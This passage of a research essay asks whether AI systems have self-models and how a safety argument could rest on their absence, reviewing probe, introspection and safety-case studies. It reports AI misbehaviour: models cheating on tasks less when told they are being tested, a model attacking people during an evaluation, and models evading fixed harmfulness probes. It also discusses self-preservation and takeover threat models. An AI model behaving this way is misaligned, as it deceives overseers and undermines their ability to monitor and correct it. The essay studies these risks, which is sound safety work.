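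Retaining information about a burst for 30 steps would also have done little to improve the network's predictions, because an action changed the signal at once and had no effect afterwards. The most likely explanation for the low score is that the network discarded information it didn't need, as recurrent networks can.

Ye's evidence that the network allows for its own actions comes from other versions of it. In one version, a fixed weighted sum of the state determined the action. After Ye disconnected the action, the network's accuracy on the first channel recovered to 74.8% of its normal level, compared with 57.2% for a control network whose actions were statistically similar noise. But a linear probe can read that action from the state by using the same weights. In another version, the program passed the action directly to the part that makes the prediction. That part can subtract the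 action's effect even though the state contains no information about the action, so a probe on the state would miss the information that the network uses. Neither version shows a network using information about its actions that is missing from the state it uses.

A further result, which Ye calls decisive, has a different flaw. Ye trained two networks to encode whether they were acting at that moment. One controlled its actions and the other did not. Their accuracy reached 95.3% and 91.9%, respectively. Ye then froze all the weights, removed the loss that had enforced the encoding, and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. The first network's accuracy stayed at 94.9%, while the second's fell to 53.9%. Ye interprets the second network's drop as the loss of a representation that served no purpose. But a training loss affects a network only by changing its weights, so removing it could not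 have made a frozen network forget anything. Something else must have caused the drop. For example, the classifier may have been adjusting continually to the most recent data during training, which it could no longer do once its weights were frozen.

Ye could test the original claim by copying the state from just after a burst into a network in a quiet period and checking whether its predictions change. Until someone does this, the probe's failure leaves open whether the network uses the trailing variable. Ye's general prediction is still interesting, because a system may well control something competently without keeping an explicit record of its own part in it, but these experiments do not establish that this happened here.

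### A stable "self" in robots

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*. They reasoned that a robot's body is the one thing common to all its tasks, so the part of its controller that stays the same across tasks is a candidate for a self.

Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, cycling repeatedly through the three tasks, while control robots practised only one. They then fed the same inputs to successive versions of each controller and grouped neurons that responded alike. They called the largest group the self, and scored each neuron on how well it kept its responses and its similarities to other neurons from one version to the next. In robots that kept changing tasks, the largest group scored on average 16.9 percentage points higher than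 the other neurons. In the first of the controller's two 150-neuron layers, this group grew to about 80 neurons. In robots that only walked, it stayed small and was hardly more stable than the rest. The pattern also appeared in a six-legged robot and a robotic arm.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also tested whether the stable group of neurons matters when a robot is learning its next behaviour. Freezing neurons in this group did less harm than freezing the same number elsewhere, while scrambling them did more. These differences appeared in 92.7% and 91.3% of resamples, respectively, when the researchers compared rewards directly, and in over 99% for both when they converted rewards to ranks first.

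The controllers probably contain a reusable core, but it may not represent the robot. The legged robots always moved on the same flat ground, under the same gravity, so the core could equally encode facts about the ground. Varying the ground and the body separately would help to distinguish the two. The stability score may also favour large groups of neurons. To compare two versions of a controller, the researchers paired each neuron with a similar one in the other version, and a neuron with 80 near-duplicates is easy to pair.

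The two papers are compatible because they use "self" in different senses. Ye looked for a variable that changes from moment to moment and records what the system has just done. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues looked for a stable core that does not change, and did not try to decode anything from it. A robot could have such a core without any record of having just moved, and Ye's network could have one too. Byrnes would not count either the variable or the core as a self-model without evidence that the system marks the body or the action as its own.

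### When a model's answer beats the probe

With language models, researchers can compare a probe with what the model says about itself. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating corrected recipes and another by earning rewards for leaving the ingredients out. When asked what they would personally put in a dish, the trained models avoided all five about 90% of the time, up from 4% before training. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and they would avoid, they named on average only 0.16 and 0.07 of the five, fewer than the untrained model's 0.48. Relying on that question would have led researchers to conclude that the models did not know their own constraints.

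Agarwal also trained probes to predict which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out. The probes read the activations at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. On 100 new dishes, the results were:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always giving each ingredient's more common outcome | 77.4% |
| Best linear probe (layer 24 of 32) | 81.6% |
| Best MLP probe (layer 24) | 83.8% |
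| The model's own answer about what it would use | 87.8% |

At the last layer, the linear probe scored 68.4%, well below the first method, which uses no activations. The model's own answer shows that it had information about what it was going to do, but a team with only this probe might have reported that it had none. The probes read a single token at four layers, while the model can use every layer and work out its answer over many tokens, so the probes' lower scores are not evidence that self-knowledge is missing. However, the gap between the best probe and the model is only 20 predictions out of 500, from one run.

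The higher score also doesn't show that the model has a self-model. Naming the ingredients is practically the first step of writing the recipe, and a model with stable habits will give similar answers to both requests without representing itself. Agarwal adds that an ingredient can be absent because the dish doesn't need it, as with soy sauce in a Scandinavian salmon dish. Almost all of the best probe's advantage came from soy sauce and sugar, which are plausible in some dishes and not in others, so the probe may have detected the cuisine. A fairer test would measure whether the model predicts its own recipes better than a different model predicts them.

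The recipes in the probing data left out garlic only 19% of the time, although both kinds of training had produced models that left out all five banned ingredients in more than 90% of ordinary recipes. The probed recipes therefore seem to come from a model that did not follow the ban. If so, the comparison between probe and answer concerns general cooking habits and is weak evidence about learned constraints.

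Self-reports can also produce false negatives. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight open models questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" In the usual chat format, 53% of the answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% claimed some experience. Without the format, the figures were 36% and 15%. Maczan then found a direction in the activations that controls the disclaimers. Adding it to Gemma 2 9B without the chat format raised the share of answers with disclaimers from 52% to 75%, the same as with the format. A model's denials or claims of inner states may therefore reflect a style of speaking that depends on the chat format.

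### Can a model notice a change to its own activations?

A model can answer many questions about itself from general knowledge. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed a test that rules this out, because the answer is nowhere in the text. The researcher computes a vector for a concept, such as "bread", by subtracting the model's activations on neutral prompts from those on prompts about the concept. The researcher tells the model that "thoughts" may be injected into its network, adds the vector to its activations in some trials, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what it is about.

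Lindsey required a model to say that it noticed something, to name the concept, to do so before its own words could give the concept away, and to remain coherent. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all these conditions in about 20% of trials. This is evidence that a change in a model's internal state can cause a correct statement about that state, which neither a failed probe nor a recipe can show. It doesn't settle whether the statement comes from a representation of the model's states as its own or from a simpler process that registers something odd.

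An independent researcher tried to repeat the result on Llama 3.1 405B and failed in all 400 trials. With weak injections, the model wrote normally and did not mention the concept. With strong ones, it wrote nonsense that included the concept. The researcher suspected that Anthropic's training had given Claude an ability that Llama lacks. But the trials covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and used a version of Llama with reduced numerical precision.

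Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, had already tested the same Llama model and Qwen3-235B by injecting 821 concepts, and both models often detected the injection. Among coherent answers, up to 31.7% of Llama's and 53.9% of Qwen's reported an injected thought. Neither model reported one in control trials without an injection, but Llama had only 50 of these trials and Qwen 30, so false-alarm rates of about 6% and 10% are still possible.

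The 400 trials on Llama failed at least partly because of the layers the independent researcher tested and what counted as success. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama detected injections most often at layer 30 and least often at layer 70, where it detected only 4.3% of them. The independent researcher tested layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, and counted a trial as a success only if the model named the concept, which happened much less often than noticing that something had happened.

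Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", regardless of which concept had been injected. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but named the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Continuing the injection had apparently made the model more likely to say the word. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. According to this account, the models have at most a very thin representation of their own states.

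At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that they had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the models said "yes" more often about themselves. Even there, with one setting, Qwen said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it agreed to either of these claims, so its answers still depended somewhat on the question, but an injection clearly makes the model more willing to agree to strange things.

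Researchers who count only a model's stated answers can also miss detections. In trials where the models denied noticing anything, the logit lens showed that the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. This difference shrank again in the last layers. Injections had the opposite effect on ordinary questions whose answer is "no", so a general tendency towards "yes" does not explain the signal.

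### Noticing an anomaly without introspecting

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even the positive results do not establish introspection, because a model that answers "yes" may have detected that the situation is odd without inspecting its own activations. To separate these explanations, they added trials that left the activations unchanged but put a strange instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X".

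Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected a fair share of real injections into their activations and raised few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But they also reported an injected thought when only the prompt was strange. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly reported any injections. Singh and colleagues then had the models choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose manipulated activations, while Gemma mostly chose no manipulation.

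Singh and colleagues make a similar point about experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, the labels came from a direction that separated ethical from unethical behaviour in short stories. The models could have predicted these labels just by judging the stories. When the researchers trained the direction on shuffled labels, so that it no longer had an obvious meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

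Singh and colleagues' strongest argument does not depend on these results. A language model uses its activations for everything it does, so it can answer correctly about an activation without a separate process that monitors it. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review also uses its own activations, and we don't usually call that introspection. Singh and colleagues would accept a claim of introspection only with evidence of a second process that monitors the first and can fail separately from it.

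The experiments on strange prompts are less conclusive about absence. A strange prompt also changes the activations, so a model that monitored its activations for anomalies might answer "yes" in both cases. Its inability to tell the causes apart would then be a limit on its self-knowledge, much as a person may feel ill without knowing whether food or a virus is the cause. The three-way test also relies on the models' answers, which can leave out information present in the middle layers. It shows that these models did not report the difference with these prompts, but they might still represent it.

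The injection tests give weak support to a limited kind of self-representation. The best evidence is that, at some layers, Lederman and Mahowald found that injection made a model more likely to answer "yes" about itself but not about another model. None of the failed versions of these tests shows that a model lacks a self-model, since a model could represent that it is an AI, represent what it can do and recognise its own messages without detecting an injected vector.

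### Where absence is still plausible

It is now hard to defend a general claim that the most capable assistants lack self-representation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of test cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model itself raised the possibility that it was the one being tested, whereas probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones may only have picked up the style of the text.

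Anthropic reports little about how the choices changed, as cheema complains, but one small experiment gives an idea. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a sister model, a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, and the line may work partly as a reminder to behave well. Still, a change in behaviour can show that a model has applied a fact to its own situation, just as Perry's professor shows that he knows the meeting is starting by getting up.

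Probes could easily miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If a model suspected a test in 95% of cases, a probe that always answered "yes" would be right 95% of the time, and a probe that detected the suspicion could improve on that by at most five percentage points. The suspicion can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security evaluation. When they recreated the situation, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Suppose researchers label prompts by whether they really are tests, and the model believes all of them are. A probe for its belief would find no difference between the two groups, and the researchers might report that the model has no view of its situation when it has a firm and partly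 mistaken one.

It is still plausible that a network lacks a self-model if it learns nothing about itself from its data and gains nothing from predicting its own outputs. The Othello network is one example, at least if distinguishing "mine" from "yours" doesn't count as a self-model. A network that forecasts the weather from past measurements could be another, as long as its forecasts don't influence the measurements it receives later. The version of Ye's network with random actions comes close. Robot controllers and game-playing agents are less likely to lack a self-model, because they have to deal with the results of their own actions.

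Language models that have only been pretrained are harder to classify. Their training data includes a great deal of text about language models, but Šekrst found that their "I" does not refer to the model that produces it. Researchers can still ask whether one of today's leading assistants lacks a particular kind of self-knowledge, such as the ability to tell a change in its activations from a strange prompt. But the broader hypothesis that such an assistant has no representation of its own situation no longer fits the evidence.

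## What else would a safety argument need if it rested on the absence of a self-model?

Suppose that a team has built a system that answers medical questions, has searched it with good probes and causal tests, and has found no self-model. To conclude that the system is safe, the team needs four premises:

1. The self-model that the team looked for is the kind that a system needs in order to be dangerous.
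2. The system has no such self-model on any input that it will meet.
3. It will still have none after it reads new material, goes through further training, or gains memory and tools.
4. A system without such a self-model cannot manipulate people, deceive them or act to preserve itself.

The probes and causal tests bear almost entirely on the second premise.

### Which self-model would make a system dangerous?

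In a comment under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes wrote that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to steer the world through its outputs. It has to know what it is doing, such as "I wrote '0' into register X", and what follows, such as that programmers read the register and change their behaviour. With both, it can learn how its decisions affect the world. Without the first, it may know a great deal about how people react to messages from computers, but it cannot use that knowledge to choose its own messages, because it does not know it is sending any.

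Byrnes proposed removing only the first kind of knowledge. To remove the second, developers would have to remove all traces of the system's influence from the data it reads, and he agreed with a commenter that this would be very difficult. The commenter had worked for a company that stripped personal details from its customer data. The stripped data met the legal standard, but the company later found it could still narrow a customer's identity down to about three people.

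On this account, the dangerous self-model represents the system's outputs as its own and connects them with their effects. If a probe fails to find that the system knows it is an AI, or knows whether its answer will be correct, that is not evidence that the system lacks this self-model.

Another commenter thought that a system is dangerous if it chooses its outputs by predicting their consequences, whether or not it has self-knowledge. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in its memory would not make it choose outputs this way. If the commenter is right, the team should test how the system chooses its answers instead of looking for self-knowledge. For example, the team could patch the system's prediction of how readers will react and check whether the answer changes.

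Google DeepMind has published a safety case with a similar first premise. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argues that a model with aims its developers did not intend could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers. They concluded that the two sources DeepMind cites for the need for situational awareness show at most that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that the "basic" level is the right threshold.

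The definition of situational awareness can also be wrong for the purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a similar argument in numbered claims. The argument requires three components for situational awareness, including knowledge of facts about language models and their deployment, and has to assume that the three make up a complete definition. The grid-world agent that tracks which body it moves has no knowledge of language models, so it would count as lacking situational awareness, even though it uses knowledge of its own outputs and their effects to achieve its goals.

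### Is the self-model absent on every input?

The team can test only a sample of inputs. Suppose that it checks 3,000 random ones with a method that never misses, and finds no self-model on any of them. The 95% upper bound on the share $r$ of inputs that produce a self-model is then

$$(1-r)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 0.1\%.$$

A system that answers a million questions a day could still form a self-model on a thousand of them. The bound also assumes that users will ask the kinds of questions that the team tested, but some users will look for prompts that make the system behave in ways its developers did not intend.

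### An oracle that reads about itself

Byrnes considered what would happen if his oracle kept reading the internet after it had found a cure for cancer. It would read many news stories about a "Self-Unaware AI Oracle" on a supercomputer in Mexico. It would add this machine to its model of the world and predict the machine's behaviour as it predicts anything else. These predictions would be imperfect, since the oracle could not simulate itself completely.

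Suppose someone now asks the system for the most likely way scientists will cure Alzheimer's disease. It might answer that the scientists in Mexico will ask their oracle, and then describe what that oracle will tell them. Byrnes warned that if the system believed this oracle was manipulative, its prediction of the oracle's answer would be manipulative too. He thought this extremely unlikely, because it would require "a bizarrely specific modeling error". As a precaution, he suggested asking for a scenario in which the scientists have no access to an AI oracle.

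His answer is too optimistic. The internet contains many stories about machines that manipulate people, so a system trained on it could easily predict that a famous AI oracle would do the same. The precaution helps, but someone has to include it in every question. It also requires the system to reason about a world without such oracles, which becomes less like the real world as more scientists use oracles.

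The third-person model could also turn into a first-person one. The oracle already represents the machine in Mexico as giving answers that doctors act on, so it lacks only the first kind of knowledge. If developers keep training it on news reports that quote the machine, the best way to predict the quotations is to work out what the machine would say, and the oracle already does much of that computation when it answers questions. Training would therefore reward connecting that computation to its model of the machine. The strict separation between world model and self-knowledge that Byrnes hoped for would prevent this, but an ordinary neural network does not have it.

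A forecast about a bank shows why a system can predict better if it knows that it affects the world, as one of Byrnes's commenters argued. Suppose that the system publishes a probability $q$ that a bank will fail, and that customers who read the forecast withdraw their money. The true probability of failure is then

$$P = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

A forecasting model that ignores its own influence might output 10%, but publishing that forecast raises the true probability to 18%. A model that accounts for its influence can output 50%, which is exactly right because publishing 50% makes the true probability 50%. Training on the results of its own forecasts can reward a model for learning about its influence, but training on a fixed archive does not, because its forecasts cannot change past events.

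Memory and tools make the third premise still harder to defend. Even if its weights never change, a system with memory can compare its earlier outputs with what happened next, as the grid-world agent does within a few steps. Testing the same network without memory would not show this. Byrnes himself thought that a self-unaware system would immediately start to model itself if someone turned it into an agent, and giving it tools comes close to doing that.

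DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in the company's safety case meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools and surrounding software. They also pointed out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase an ability that its safety case requires the model to lack. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* predicts that any future version of its safety case will drop the argument from inability.

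### Can a system be dangerous without a self-model?

Byrnes thought that manipulation, deception, self-preservation and reproduction were impossible for a system that does not know it is a computation running in the physical world. To stop people from switching it off, for example, it would have to foresee that they might do so and that one of its outputs could prevent it.

A commenter replied that evolution has no self-awareness, yet it preserves itself and improves, filling the world with things that evolve and producing organisms that evolve faster than their ancestors did. Byrnes distinguished three kinds of system. The first takes self-preserving actions no more often than chance. The second starts at random and then repeats what works, like a population of bacteria. The third foresees the result and acts for that reason, as people do. He initially put a self-unaware oracle in the first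 group. Later he accepted that some repetition of what works always occurs, and argued that only foresight is unusually dangerous.

Another commenter pointed out that selection can favor actions with good consequences for a system even if the system doesn't notice those consequences. If some prediction projects have biases that help them survive, older projects will tend to have those biases, and new projects may copy them. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying popular features from one camera to the next, which nobody worries about. The commenter replied that cameras do not learn, and a learning system gives selection many more ways to influence people.

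The failing bank shows how this could happen. Suppose that the developers score each forecast by its squared error, so that lower scores are better. The expected score is

$$P(1-q)^2 + (1-P)q^2 = 0.1 + 0.6\,q(1-q).$$

The honest forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the worst possible score. A forecast of 100% scores 0.10, because it makes the bank fail nine times out of ten. If the developers publish forecasts from many versions of the system and keep the versions that score best, they will end up with ones that forecast 0% or 100%. Some of these will cause bank failures, even if none of them represents itself or its readers.

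Byrnes asked for an example of a global catastrophe caused by a system without foresight. In reply, a commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill computer memory with zeros. It stumbles on a security flaw and then on the network, where it gets more zeros by flooding other machines with traffic, and it eventually produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The first steps are believable. Another commenter recalled a program that won a competition by taking up so much memory that its rivals could not run, although it had no information about them. But the first commenter admitted that the full scenario would take a lot of luck, and that people would have many chances to notice and stop the program before it became lethal.

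The fourth premise is therefore plausible for deception that a system plans, but not for deception in general. A text predictor that has learned from fraudulent emails can write a new one without a plan or self-model. The premise also doesn't cover harm without deception. Byrnes imagined asking his oracle for a cancer cure and getting a treatment that starts a plague, because the system had treated the plague as an irrelevant detail.

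Ordinary software has already caused great harm without any self-model. DeepMind's reviewers mention a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers use both cases to argue that severe harm does not require great stealth, although Knight Capital's loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for "severe".

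### When developers train or select against the probe

A probe's failure to find a self-model is weaker evidence that the network lacks one if developers used the same probe to train the network. The training may have removed the self-model, or it may have moved the self-model to where the probe cannot read it, since either change would improve the probe's score.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found both kinds of change when researchers trained language models to be less harmful, using probe scores as the only signal of which answers were harmful. Models trained against fixed probes soon learned to produce activations that the probes classed as harmless while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, the models did become less harmful. A newly trained linear probe could still detect harmfulness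 about as well as in the original models.

Training against a fixed self-model probe could make the probe fail while the self-model remained. Refitting the probe during training could make the network behave better, but a new probe might still find the self-model. Neither result would support a claim that the self-model is absent. The training method also affects whether a property stays detectable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity stayed detectable when models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but ordinary training on examples led to partial evasion.

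Training that makes a probe less sensitive can greatly weaken the evidence from a negative result. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 10%, for example, a negative result would lower the probability of a self-model from 50% to 49%, instead of to 17%.

Using the probe only to choose among finished networks causes a similar problem. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that all have a self-model, and the probe has a 20% chance of missing it in each one. On average, four networks will pass. If the team publishes the result for one of these and doesn't mention the other 19 networks, readers will think the evidence for absence is much stronger than it is. Developers who change the training data each time the probe finds a self-model are also training against the probe, only more slowly.

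The team should therefore report how many networks it tried and hold some tests back from training and selection. These tests should use different labels and methods from the original probe.

### Other grounds for absence

The design of a system can provide a stronger reason than probing to conclude that it has no self-model, because an argument based on design can apply to every input. Barez and colleagues mention an early example of such reasoning, Minsky and Papert's 1969 study of which functions particular kinds of network could not represent.

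A design with no path from the system's outputs back to its world model would best support the claim that the system lacks a self-model. The developers would train it on a fixed archive that contains none of its outputs, erase its memory after each question, and never train it on the results of its answers. The system then could not learn from experience what its outputs do. One commenter suggested that a lack of such feedback would be enough to make a system self-unaware, but thought this very hard to achieve in a system that keeps receiving information about the world.

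Byrnes sketched a stricter design, which he called possible but not realistic. Engineers would define a vast collection of world models, none of which contains anything labelled "me" or "my actions". A simple controller would then select the model whose predictions best match the data. This would rule out an explicit label, but a sufficiently flexible world model might still contain something that works like one. Information about the machine may also leak into the world model through faults, such as a computation whose result depends on the exact timing of hardware operations.

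Developers could also remove material about AI systems from the training data. The network would then be unlikely to know what a language model is or to recognise a description of itself. But it could still learn the effects of its outputs from feedback, as the grid-world agent does. Filters also miss some of this material, and a system that has to answer questions about current events will soon read about AI.

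A safety argument is about how a system behaves, and behavioural tests, such as switching the agent's body in the grid world, measure this most directly. Like probes, though, they cover only a sample of inputs. A more basic problem is that a system with a good self-model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Behavioural tests are therefore least reliable for the systems that would be most dangerous. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety measures based on behaviour may fail with a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

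| Ground | Premise it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No path from outputs to the world model | 2, and 3 while the design stays the same | Leaks, and memory or tools that someone adds later |
| No training data about AI systems | 2, for knowledge of being an AI | What the system learns from feedback or new reading |
| Behavioural tests | 2, and 4 in part | Rare inputs, and systems that recognise a test |
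| Failed probes and causal tests | 2 | Self-models that the methods cannot detect |

None of these supports the first premise. To support it, the team needs a separate analysis of the ways the system could cause harm and which of them require it to know about itself.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence, including empirical evidence from tests of behaviour and mechanistic evidence about what happens inside a model. It lists more than 25 core references for empirical evidence but only six for mechanistic evidence, so a safety case built mainly on probes would have few precedents.

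Combining different kinds of evidence helps most when they would fail for different reasons. Suppose the design and training data of the medical system make a self-model improbable, say 10%. If probes with a sensitivity of 80% then found no self-model, the probability would fall to about 2%. The probes could detect a self-model that arose despite the design, and the design makes it less likely that there is one for the probes to miss. The starting probability would be much higher for a chat assistant that has read about itself and remembers its conversations, so the same probe result would leave a higher probability of a self-model.

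But the argument is no stronger than its weakest premise. If each of the four premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. A safety case should therefore list and answer the known objections to each premise, called defeaters. One of the defeaters in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is that a misaligned AI can cause harm even if it lacks situational awareness. The safety case also needs protections that would work if the system did have a self-model, such as monitoring and limits on its access.

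### How an outside evaluator weighed a similar argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a leading developer argues that its models are safe. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. None of the eight claims is that the models lack a self-model. The report instead lists self-knowledge among the limitations, because the models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

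METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

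The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Applying the same standard to a claim that a system has no self-model, an evaluator would ask what the system could do if the claim were false. A weak system might not be able to do much, in which case the risk would be low whatever the probes had found. For a very capable system, the evaluator would need good evidence that the search would have detected a self-model if there were one.

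Arguments from limited capability can quickly become outdated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public information, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in mid-July. DeepMind's reviewers recommend that a safety case state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it. For the medical system, this could include changing an answer after reading about itself in the news, or giving different advice when it has reason to expect doctors to follow it.
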